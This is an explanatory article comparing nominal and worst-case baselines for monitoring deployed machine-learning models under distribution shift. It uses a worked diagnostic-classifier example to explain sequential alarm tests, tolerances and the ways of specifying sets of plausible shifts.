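# Worst-case and nominal performance baselines for monitoring deployed models under distribution shift

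## What a performance baseline is and why distribution shift makes its choice matter

A performance baseline is the reference level against which an organisation judges a deployed machine-learning model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier, for instance, usually knows the classifier's error rate on a set of test patients and can compare later error rates with that figure. The comparison is straightforward while new patients resemble the test patients. When they no longer do, the hospital has to decide what performance to expect. The usual reference is the nominal baseline, the model's measured performance on data like its training data. The alternative is a worst-case baseline, the worst performance the model would show over a stated set of plausible changes in the data.

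Practice in setting baselines is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025, lists the setting of performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current monitoring. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", which specify how far a system can depart from a baseline before a review or correction is triggered. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, similarly asked what triggers a closer assessment of a device and how its users define degradation. The agency added that retrospective tests and static benchmarks may help to establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

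### Risk, shift and harm

A baseline is a value of the model's risk, and risk here has a technical meaning: the model's expected loss on a given distribution of data. A loss function scores each prediction against the true answer, and the risk is the average score over all the cases that the distribution could produce:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X stands for the inputs (such as a patient's laboratory values), Y for the true label, f for the model and ℓ for the loss. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Developers estimate the risk from labelled cases because they can't observe it directly, but once a model is in use, the labels often come late or not at all.

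By this definition, every risk is specific to one loss and one distribution. The choice of loss can hide a decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients by their likelihood of injury about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. A hospital with a baseline for ranking alone would have missed this drift. The choice of distribution matters at least as much. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) fitted a model to West Virginia census data to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, so the same model's risk was 30% in one state and 39% in the other.

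Distribution shift is the name for such a difference between the data that a developer used to validate a model and the data that the model meets in use. Guan and colleagues sort shifts by what changes:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A developer trains a model on elderly patients, for example, and a clinic applies it to younger ones.
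- In label shift the labels change in frequency, while the patients within each class look as they did before. A disease outbreak has this effect if the new cases resemble the old ones.
- In concept shift the relation between inputs and labels changes. New clinical guidelines may attach a different diagnosis to the same set of findings.

Real shifts rarely fit a single category. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, and mutations or partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

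Many shifts do not harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a case in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes lie so far apart that a model able to separate them before the shift can still do so afterwards. They call a shift benign if the risk falls, stays level or rises by an insignificant amount, and harmful if the risk rises by more than an amount fixed in advance. In their view, alarms should depend on whether a shift is benign or harmful, and whether it is a covariate or label shift is secondary. Later work on monitoring has adopted this distinction. For example, in *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models that classify tabular data, and they treat an alarm on a benign shift as a false alarm.

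Whether a given rise in error is harmful in this sense depends on the baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline also decides which shifts count as harmful.

### Baseline, tolerance and alarm line

In terms of risk, the nominal baseline is the model's risk on the validation distribution. The worst-case baseline is the model's highest risk on any distribution in the plausible set, which is the collection of shifted distributions that the model might encounter in use. Calculating the worst-case baseline requires specifying this set first. There are several ways to bound the set, and the worst-case baseline depends heavily on the bound.

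To either baseline the operator adds a tolerance, the margin that it accepts before an alarm is due. The sum is the alarm line:

alarm line = baseline + tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the nominal version, in which an alarm should be raised once the deployed model's risk exceeds the validation risk plus the tolerance. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) keep the same form and call the validation risk a "benchmark nominal risk". The tolerance can also be a proportion of the baseline instead of a fixed number of points, or an operator can leave out the baseline and set an absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy.

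The tolerance is a judgement about how large a real decline has to be before anyone should act on it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) asks a domain expert to set that size beforehand, because alarms about negligible changes lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding. Monitors handle chance fluctuations in the measured error rate separately, using statistical tests that stay valid under continuous checking.

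A small example gives these terms numbers. A diagnostic classifier serves two groups of patients. Routine patients make up 80% of cases, and it errs on 5% of them. Complex patients make up the other 20%, and it errs on 30% of them. The nominal risk is therefore

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

Suppose the hospital thinks that complex cases might rise to 40% of the total, but no further, and that the error rate within each group will stay as it is. The worst distribution in this plausible set is the one with the most complex cases, and the worst-case risk is

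0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.

With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the nominal alarm line sits at 12%.

Both figures are averages over all patients, so they can hide worse performance in a subgroup. Singh and colleagues give the example of a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. That gap may matter little overall but still include a serious decline for some subgroup. Similarly, if the diagnostic classifier's error on complex patients rose from 30% to 40%, its overall risk would rise to exactly 12%, which would not yet call for an alarm.

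### Three jobs for one number

Organisations use baselines for at least three purposes, and a figure that suits one of them may suit another badly.

Before deployment, a baseline is the level of performance that the seller states and the buyer relies on. The EU's AI Act will require such a statement for high-risk systems. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on which annex of the Act covers the system. The paragraph on declared accuracy does not specify the data distribution on which the provider must measure it. Yet the same article also requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, and a single nominal figure is weak evidence of that.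 Some systems fall short of their stated performance in practice. Cai and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the performance of a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic, used in hundreds of American hospitals, to be "substantially worse" than the vendor had claimed.

Before purchase, the baseline helps buyers decide whether the model is good enough to buy. During use, it sets the alarm threshold for judging whether something has happened that calls for action.

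The last use of a baseline is to compare models with one another, or with the people whose work they might take over. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares a model with people. Researchers tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service. Their baseline was the performance of the first human reader, and they counted the system as no worse if it came within a 5% margin. The system found more of the cancers than the first reader (a sensitivity of 0.541 against 0.437) and was slightly worse at clearing healthy women (a specificity of 0.943 against 0.952), but within the margin. When the team then ran the system at 12 working sites, a distribution shift made a new decision threshold necessary, so the favourable comparison on retrospective data did not settle how the system should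 be set up in live use.

The choice between nominal and worst-case risk can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival to the diagnostic classifier errs on 12% of both routine and complex patients. Its nominal risk is 12%, which is worse than the classifier's 10%. Its worst-case risk is also 12%, because changing the patient mix doesn't change its error rate, so it ranks above the classifier, whose worst-case risk is 15%.

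A worst-case figure is a stricter standard than a nominal one for choosing a model, but a more lenient one for monitoring it. Suppose the hospital buys only classifiers with a stated risk of at most 12%. The original classifier qualifies on its nominal figure of 10% but fails on its worst-case figure of 15%. In monitoring, the stated figure becomes the upper limit for the observed risk, so a higher figure leaves the model more room. An error rate of 14% is above the nominal alarm line of 12%, but below a worst-case baseline of 15% even before the hospital adds any tolerance.

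### Two events with the same error rate

Whether that extra room is a benefit or a danger depends on what caused the rise. Two events could each raise the classifier's error rate to 14%. In event A, complex cases rise from 20% to 36% of all cases, perhaps because a neighbouring clinic has begun to refer its complex cases, and the classifier performs on each group as it did in validation. In event B, the mix of cases does not change, but a fault doubles the error rate on routine cases from 5% to 10%.

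| Situation | Share of complex cases | Error, routine | Error, complex | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Worst case in the plausible set | 40% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Event A: more complex cases | 36% | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Event B: fault affecting routine cases | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |

The classifier misjudges 140 of every 1,000 patients in each event. In event A, 108 of the 140 are complex patients, whereas in event B, 80 are routine patients, up from 40 before the fault.

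Singh and colleagues use a standard method to split such a change in average loss into the change that the new inputs would have caused at the old error rates and the change due to the new error rates. Cai and colleagues show that an analyst can make a similar split by any attribute of the cases, and patient type is the natural one here. All 4 points of event A then come from the change in the mix of patients, while all 4 points of event B come from the change in error rates within groups. An alarm line applied to the overall risk depends only on the total, which is 4 points for both events.

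Events like these occur in practice, and it is not always possible to tell from the data which one has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, and more of them will then leave. It may also fall because a join between two database tables has failed and filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. A change in the population may call for retraining or recalibrating the model, whereas a failed join calls for repairing the pipeline. In medicine, the equipment can have a similar effect, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found in a comparison of three devices.

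Mistaking one cause for the other makes performance estimates measurably worse. Leest and colleagues estimated the subscriber model's current F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) without new labels. A method that attributes every shift to the population had an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had really changed and 0.16 when the join had failed. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of only 0.09 in the failed-join case. These changes were simulated on one dataset, so the sizes of the errors will not carry over to other systems, but their direction is what one would expect from a method that assumes the wrong cause.

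For the diagnostic classifier, the nominal alarm line at 12% triggers an alarm in both events, while a line at the worst-case 15% triggers one in neither. One could argue for treating the events alike, since patients face the same overall error rate in both. One could also argue for treating them differently, because the hospital foresaw a case mix like event A's when it drew up the plausible set, whereas event B is a fault that someone could find and repair. The 15% line misses that fault only because a heavier case mix could have produced the same error rate. Should a monitor raise an alarm for A, B, or both, and which baseline would achieve that?

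## How monitors use nominal performance as the baseline

Both events put the classifier's risk above the nominal alarm line of 12%. Whether and how soon a monitor raises an alarm depends on how it accounts for chance. The hospital can only count errors among patients whose true diagnosis has come back, and that count can rise by chance even when the classifier has not gotten worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas published a test in 2022 that addresses this problem, and later monitors build on it.

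### The test step by step

The test decides between two hypotheses about the deployed model:

H₀: deployment risk ≤ validation risk + tolerance

H₁: deployment risk > validation risk + tolerance

Labelled cases arrive one after another, and after each case the monitor either continues or stops with an alarm. If H₀ is true, the probability that it ever raises an alarm must be at most δ, however long it runs. The procedure has three steps:

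1. Before deployment, the developer computes an upper confidence bound U on the validation risk. This is the error rate in the validation sample plus a margin for sampling error.
2. After each labelled case t in deployment, the monitor computes a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the deployment risk. This bound has to be valid at every moment at once, so the chance that it ever exceeds the true risk is small.
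3. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + tolerance.

If H₀ is true, an alarm can occur only if U lies below the true validation risk or Lₜ at some point lies above the true deployment risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically allow each of these errors a probability of δ/2, so the chance of a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee requires a bounded loss, such as 0-1 loss, and independent cases, but it doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what kind of shift might occur.

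The lower bound is harder to build. One way is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value of the risk, say 12%. The gambler starts with one unit of capital and stakes a little on each patient being misdiagnosed, at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly 12%. With one reasonable stake, every error multiplies the capital by 1.176 and every correct diagnosis multiplies it by 0.976. If the true risk is 12% or less, the bets don't favor the gambler, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever grows 40-fold is at most 2.5%. Once the capital has grown that much, the monitor rules out 12%. The lower bound is the smallest risk that the monitor has not yet ruled out.

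If the diagnostic classifier's true risk is 14%, the gambler's capital grows by about 0.18% per patient with the best stake, so it takes roughly 2,000 labelled patients to rule out a risk of 12%. A real monitor will usually take longer because the best stake isn't known in advance.

The upper bound also delays alarms. Suppose the classifier misdiagnosed 100 of 1,000 validation patients and the hospital sets δ at 5%. The simplest margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(1/0.025) / 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points, so an alarm requires a lower bound above 16.3%. A margin that accounts for the low variance of the errors is much tighter, but even an exact binomial limit puts U at 12.0%, and the lower bound must then exceed 14.0%. Both events have a risk of 14%, so the monitor would almost certainly miss them. With 10,000 validation patients and the same error rate, U falls to 10.6%, and the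 monitor could detect either event after about 4,300 labelled patients. The stated alarm line is 12%, but the effective line also depends on the size of the validation sample. In the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 validation cases left a margin of about 2.5 points, half the tolerance they used.

### Why a monitor cannot repeat an ordinary test

A hospital might prefer to run a standard significance test every week. At the 5% level, such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the hospital runs it once, on a sample whose size it fixed in advance. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 93%. Tests on accumulating data share observations, so this probability rises more slowly, but it still rises with repeated testing.

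Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the effect on simulated data with a true mean of 0.6. They compared the usual lower bound, based on the normal approximation, with the betting bound, allowing each an error rate of 10%. Both stayed within that limit when checked once, but when they were rechecked as the sample grew to 1,000 cases, the usual bound's error rate soon exceeded 10%, while the betting bound's did not. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also warns that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

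Dividing the permitted error among the looks, for instance half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, makes the ordinary test valid. The repaired test is more conservative than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between successive samples. In the same simulations, its bound was looser than the betting bound at every sample size, so it would have taken longer to detect a real decline. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, also avoids the problem of repeated looks, but it requires the analyst to know the distributions involved, and a hospital doesn't know them.

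### What the experiments found

The main simulation used two overlapping classes and a classifier that was optimal when 25% of cases belonged to class 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas varied that share from 10% to 90%, with a tolerance of 5 points and up to 2,000 labelled cases, and repeated each setting 250 times. The test needed fewer cases to detect more harmful shifts. The tighter bounds detected harmful shifts more often and earlier.

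The test separated harmful from benign changes on real images. A small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with zigzags, and the tolerance was 10 points. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm, although they arguably look the least damaged to a person. In a second experiment, a model gave each photograph a set of candidate labels, and the monitored loss was the share of sets that missed the correct label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

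These results support the claim that the test can ignore benign shifts. They are weaker evidence about clinical use, where changes are less clear-cut than fog and labels arrive late. The test can work with delayed labels, but the labelling delay adds to the detection delay.

### The running average and late faults

In most deployments, the risk keeps changing over time. For this setting, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since deployment began. The betting bound assumes a constant mean, so it is no longer valid, and they use a different bound that allows the mean to change. In a simulation where the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points every 200 cases, this version consistently detected the harmful increase in risk.

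A running average has a long memory, however. Suppose the diagnostic classifier works normally for 5,000 labelled patients and event B then raises its risk to 14%. After m more patients, the running risk is

(5,000 × 10% + m × 14%) / (5,000 + m).

This reaches 12% only when m is 5,000. Until then H₀ is still true by its own definition, and even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the risk would have no reason to raise an alarm. In general, a fault that begins after n cases needs another

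n × tolerance / (rise − tolerance)

cases to bring the running risk to the alarm line. A worse fault gets there sooner: a rise of 10 points would take 1,250 patients instead of 5,000. Good early performance has the opposite effect. If the classifier had erred on only 8% of the first 5,000 patients, event B would need 10,000 more. The monitor thus becomes less responsive the longer a model has worked well, which is awkward for a hospital that is worried about a sudden pipeline fault in the third year.

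One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does, so that old cases don't dilute the evidence of a new fault. This guarantees an average of at least 1/δ cases before the first false alarm, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising one. At a δ of 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of 10,000, the hospital would have to run each test at a δ of 0.01%, which makes every test slower to raise an alarm.

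Another remedy is to monitor the current risk instead of the average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines a violation as any moment when the true risk exceeds a level the user chooses. Zhang and colleagues keep the running average because they want to detect persistent decline, not momentary violations. That is reasonable where an alarm leads to costly retraining, but the current risk is more useful for a fault that someone could repair within the hour.

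### Adding machine-made labels

All of these delays are counted in labelled cases, and labels are expensive. Zhang and colleagues try to get more out of each one. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, keeps the hypotheses and the alarm rule of the 2022 test but changes the estimate of the risk. A second model supplies labels for the many cases that have no true label, and a few true labels correct its mistakes:

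estimated risk = machine-label error on unlabelled cases + (true error on labelled cases − machine-label error on the same labelled cases)

Suppose the machine labels imply an error rate of 11% among the unlabelled patients. Among the labelled patients, they imply 10.5%, while the true figure is 14%. The machine labels therefore understate the error by 3.5 points, and adding this to 11% gives a corrected estimate of 14.5%. The correction is right on average even if the machine labels are poor, so the limit on false alarms still holds. Good machine labels reduce the random variation in the estimate, so the lower bound rises faster.

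Poor machine labels could slow the monitor down. The corrected estimate for a single step can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and the bound must allow for this wider range. The method therefore multiplies both machine-label terms by a weight based on how well the machine labels have tracked the true errors in recent data. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the method is faster only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

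The main experiments used 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step and allowed a lenient false-alarm probability of 25%. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the risk crossed the alarm threshold at step 600. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the prediction-powered version at about step 760. When the monitored model supplied the machine labels and the loss also accounted for its confidence, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. A monitor that used no true labels in deployment never raised an alarm in the noise experiment.

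The language-model task is closer to current uses of AI. It monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on questions from several benchmarks, including medical ones. From step 200, the researchers made the questions harder by selecting ones that a larger model had answered wrongly. The risk crossed the alarm line at step 280. The test that used only true labels responded at about step 530, and the prediction-powered test at about step 500. The prediction-powered test therefore cut the delay after the crossing from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. At 16 cases per step, the model still handled about 3,500 questions during the shorter delay.

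A better labelling model further shortened the wait before the alarm. The table shows the average step at which the alarm was raised in the language-model task, first with the weight fixed at 1 and then with the weight set from recent data.

| Labelling model | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
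| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the wait after the crossing fell to 170 steps, about a third less than with true labels alone. The weakest labeller with a fixed weight gave almost no improvement. The benefit therefore depends on a labelling model that is clearly competent at the task, and a hospital that had one for its own patients might have reason to use it for the diagnoses instead.

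### Decline from a baseline or breach of a specification

The tests so far check whether a model has become worse. A hospital may care more about whether the model is still good enough. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat these as separate tests. A deviation test checks whether performance has dropped from its pre-deployment level by more than the tolerance. A specification test checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum, regardless of past performance. They recommend deviation tests for showing that performance has held up, and specification tests for regulatory compliance and clinical safety standards.

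A deviation test and a specification can disagree in either direction. Suppose the hospital requires a risk of at most 12%. A classifier whose risk rises from 4% to 9% fails a deviation test with a 2-point tolerance but still meets the specification. The rise is still worth investigating because the error rate has more than doubled. Conversely, a classifier with a validation risk of 13% that performs the same in deployment passes the deviation test but breaches the specification from its first day.

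Specification tests also have a statistical advantage because the minimum is a fixed number. They don't need an estimate of validation risk or a margin added to it, so all of δ can go to the lower bound. In the running example, a specification of 12% equals the nominal alarm line. With a validation sample of 1,000 patients, a deviation test will almost certainly miss a risk of 14%, but a specification test could detect it after about 1,650 labelled patients if the fault is present from the start.

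Their other advantage is that the reference does not move. If the hospital revalidated its classifier every year and took the latest result as the new baseline, the risk could rise from 10% to 12% and then to 14% without ever exceeding that year's alarm line. A specification of 12% would catch this increase in the second year. Using both tests seems sensible, since Dolin and colleagues describe them as complementary. Neither test will find a fault that the overall average hides, so they also propose a test for changes in how errors are distributed across different kinds of patients.

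### What current guidance recommends

Guidance for practitioners is clear about setting a baseline but much vaguer about how to choose the numbers. *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation*, a best practice published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, for its customers, is typical. It recommends establishing baseline metrics during training and validation and setting up alerts for when key indicators fall below "acceptable thresholds", but it doesn't explain how to work out those thresholds. It also recommends basing the severity of an alert on the business impact of the decline.

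AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* mainly recommends collecting production data over a representative period and using the system's actual performance as the baseline, even where this differs from the release criteria. However, its list of practical considerations suggests using the training data or a representative validation set.

These choices lead to different alarm lines. Models usually make fewer errors on training data than on new cases, so a baseline from training data tends to be too low and cause needless alarms. Early production data reflect the patients the hospital treats, including seasonal variation, but they also include the effects of any fault present at launch. If event B had begun on the first day, the hospital would have recorded a baseline of 14% and an alarm line of 16%, and would have treated the fault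 as normal.

Many organisations are not yet choosing between such options. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Rao and colleagues quote repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods.

### The case for nominal baselines, and the unexplained tolerance

A hospital can measure a nominal baseline with a single labelled sample, without predicting how its patients will change. The result is in units that clinicians understand, such as wrong diagnoses per hundred patients. With enough data, the monitor can also detect a decline from any cause, including causes that nobody thought of. This matters for event B, because a list of expected shifts would probably not have included that fault.

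Comparing a model's risk with its fixed validation risk also avoids two problems seen in monitors that look for any departure from a stable stream of data. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested one such method, the conformal test martingale. It did not detect a harmful shift introduced at the start, because the shifted data were consistent with one another. It also responded in much the same way to a slow benign drift as to a slow harmful one.

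The weak point is the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas take it as given, as do Zhang and colleagues. In a footnote, Dolin and colleagues leave it to "application-specific considerations" about what drop in performance is clinically meaningful. AWS leaves it to the customer. None of them derives a value or gives a method for choosing one. The mathematics guarantees that a monitor will rarely raise an alarm when the drop is within the tolerance, but it doesn't determine what the tolerance should be.

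The choice of tolerance strongly affects which events raise an alarm. The experiments by Podkopaev and Ramdas alone use tolerances of 5 points, 10 points and, for a different loss, 10% of the baseline. Applied to the diagnostic classifier, these would put the alarm line at 15%, 20% and 11%. Both events are well above the line at 11%, but neither is at 15%, and at 20% the error rate could double without an alarm. If the hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, a 2-point tolerance accepts up to 200 additional wrong diagnoses in that time, and a 5-point tolerance accepts up to 500. Choosing between these figures seems to require considering the harm from a wrong diagnosis and the cost of investigating an alarm, yet the statistical literature treats the choice as an input.

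The tolerance probably also serves as an allowance for ordinary change. A hospital that expects its case mix to vary will widen the margin to avoid constant alarms, which amounts to an unwritten forecast of that variation. A 5-point tolerance gives the classifier an alarm threshold of 15%, which equals its worst-case risk when complex cases make up at most 40% of patients. But the worst-case figure rests on a stated assumption about the case mix, which a colleague or regulator can dispute.

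## How the set of plausible shifts is specified

With two groups of patients and fixed error rates, the 40% limit on complex cases is enough to define the plausible set. Most deployed models use many more inputs, and a hospital can't set a limit for every combination of them, so it needs a compact rule for which parts of the data may change and by how much. Researchers use four main kinds of rule.

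### Subpopulations above a minimum share

One rule covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share s of the validation population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define subpopulations by a chosen set of attributes Z, such as age or patient type. With P as the validation distribution of those attributes, a shifted distribution Q belongs to the plausible set if

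P = a·Q + (1 − a)·Q′ for some a ≥ s,

where Q′ describes the remaining patients. No type of patient can then become more than 1/s times as common as it was in validation. With s = 0.5, complex cases can at most double, from 20% to 40%.

The worst-case risk is the average risk in the worst fraction s of the population, ranked by expected loss given Z. For the diagnostic classifier, the worst half of the population consists of all the complex patients (20% of the total) and some of the routine ones (30% of the total), so the worst-case risk is

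(0.2 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%) / 0.5 = 15%.

This rule doesn't require anyone to list the vulnerable groups beforehand. Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors differed significantly between groups once the researchers grouped patients by age and race together instead of by each separately.

### Distributions within a distance

A second approach measures how far a shifted distribution lies from the validation distribution and sets a maximum distance, or radius, r:

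{Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r}

A common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up q·ln(q/p) over all types of patient, where p is a type's old share and q its new one. For a rise in complex cases to 40%, it is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.105.

A radius of 0.105 on the patient mix therefore gives the same worst-case risk of 15%. The share rule also fits this form. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that it corresponds to a divergence that depends only on the largest ratio of new to old probability. A share of 0.5 is a radius of ln 2, or 0.69, on that scale.

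Transport distances, also known as Wasserstein distances, instead measure the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into another. If turning a routine case into a complex one counts as a distance of 1, the distance between 20% and 40% complex cases is 0.2. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Liang and Veeravalli, 2023) uses the set of distributions within a given distance, or radius, of a labelled sample's distribution. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the sample's own distribution.

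For transport distances, Guo (2026) proves in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that if the loss has a maximum rate of change as the data move, the worst-case risk exceeds the nominal risk by at most that rate times the radius. In the example, the error rate rises by 25 points per unit of cost, so a radius of 0.2 adds 5 points to the nominal 10%.

### Changes in one conditional distribution

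A hospital may expect its doctors' habits to change but not its patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by splitting the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed (K), those that may change given K (M), and the rest (V):

P(K) · P(M | K) · P(V | K, M) → P(K) · Q(M | K) · P(V | K, M)

Only the middle term changes, and the share rule limits how much it can change. In their study of a model for diagnosing sepsis, M was whether a doctor ordered a particular test. When they let the distribution of all the model's inputs shift, with a share of 0.6, the worst-case subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the hospital's, but the age distribution stayed the same when only test orders could shift.

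Holding more variables fixed makes the set smaller. Suppose that a quarter of the diagnostic classifier's patients are over 75, and that complex cases make up 65% of this group and 5% of the younger patients, so 20% of all patients are complex cases. If the hospital holds the age distribution fixed and applies s = 0.5 within each age group, the share of complex cases can double from 5% to 10% among the younger patients, but can only rise from 65% to 100% among the older ones. The overall share can then reach 32.5% instead of 40%, and the worst-case risk falls from 15% to about 13%.

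### Changes in a named mechanism

The most specific rule describes how a mechanism, such as a hospital's policy on testing, would change. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, add a parameter δ to the log-odds of an event. If η is the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a patient of a given age and disease status, the shifted probability is

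P_δ(test | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + δ),

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The plausible set contains all the distributions with δ between stated limits. In the running example, the event is that a patient is complex. Its log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 in validation and −0.41 at the 40% limit, so δ can be at most about 0.98.

The method can give sick and healthy patients separate parameters, or change several mechanisms at once. The hospital must have recorded the relevant variables and must know what each mechanism depends on. Thams and colleagues warn that a poor choice produces strange results. If testing depends on age as well as disease, but the analyst models it as depending on disease alone, a change in testing would imply that the patients' ages had changed too, which no new testing policy could cause.

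### The same size on a wider distribution

The table below compares the rules for the running example, with each size set so that complex cases can reach 40%. The last column applies the same size to the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For the transport distance, this column assumes that turning a correct diagnosis into a wrong one also counts as a distance of 1.

| Measure of size | Value | Lowest share of complex cases in the set | Worst-case risk, patient mix only | Worst-case risk, inputs and labels jointly |
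|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation share | s = 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Kullback-Leibler radius | 0.105 | about 4% | 15% | about 26% |
| Transport radius | 0.2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Log-odds change, up or down | 0.98 | about 9% | 15% | not applicable |

The sets differ at the lower end, which doesn't matter for this classifier because it makes fewer errors when there are fewer complex cases. The difference would matter for a model that did worse on routine patients.

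The joint figures are higher because the patients the classifier misdiagnoses now count as a subpopulation. The classifier misdiagnoses 100 of the 1,000 validation patients. The worst half of the population can include all 100 of them and only 400 of the 900 patients it diagnoses correctly, so the risk is 20%. Under the Kullback-Leibler radius, the share of complex cases rises only to 27% in the worst distribution, but the error rate rises from 5% to 14% among routine patients and from 30% to 58% among complex ones.

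None of the mechanisms the hospital has in mind would produce such a change. A neighbouring clinic may refer more complex patients, but it can't select the ones the classifier will misdiagnose. According to Li and colleagues, defining subpopulations on inputs and labels together is the most conservative choice.

The wider, joint sets have the advantage of including Event B, the fault that doubles the error rate on routine patients, which every set that changes only the patient mix leaves out. But they also raise the worst-case baseline to 20% or more, well above the 14% error rate that the fault causes. A hospital that includes a shift in the plausible set accepts the resulting level of error in advance as normal.

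### The laboratory-testing example

Even a set of shifts in only one conditional distribution can include shifts that could not happen. Thams and colleagues show this with simulated patients, half of whom are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A model diagnoses patients with 75% accuracy from the test result and whether a doctor ordered the test. It classifies all untested patients as healthy because most of them are.

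Now suppose that testing can change under the share rule while the proportion of sick patients stays fixed. Within each group, an event with probability p can rise to p/s, up to a maximum of 100%. Healthy patients have a 27% chance of being tested, and sick patients have a 27% chance of not being tested. These chances can both reach 100% when the share s is 0.27 or lower, so in the worst case doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones. The model then misses every sick patient, and its accuracy falls to 16%.

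A user could not tell this from the number 0.27. Li and colleagues give 20% as an example of a minimum share that one might choose from first principles, and in the laboratory example a conditional share of 20% already produces the impossible world.

Thams and colleagues suggest refining the set in rounds instead. An analyst finds the worst distribution in the set and shows it to domain experts, who narrow the set if the distribution is unrealistic. In their illustration this took three rounds:

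| Permitted change in testing | Worst distribution in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | All healthy and no sick patients tested | 16% |
| Any general change, but a limited difference between sick and healthy patients | Nobody tested | 50% |
| The same log-odds change for everyone, with overall testing down by at most 20 points | Less testing in both groups | 69% |

Narrowing the set thus cut the worst-case risk from 84% to 31% without any change to the model or the data. The reasons for narrowing it are sensible, and a buyer might face the final scenario, in which a hospital can afford fewer tests. But a developer could use the same procedure to trim the set until the risk looked acceptable. Thams and colleagues propose showing experts the worst distribution alongside its loss, though it would probably be safer to have the experts judge whether the distribution is plausible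 before they see the loss.

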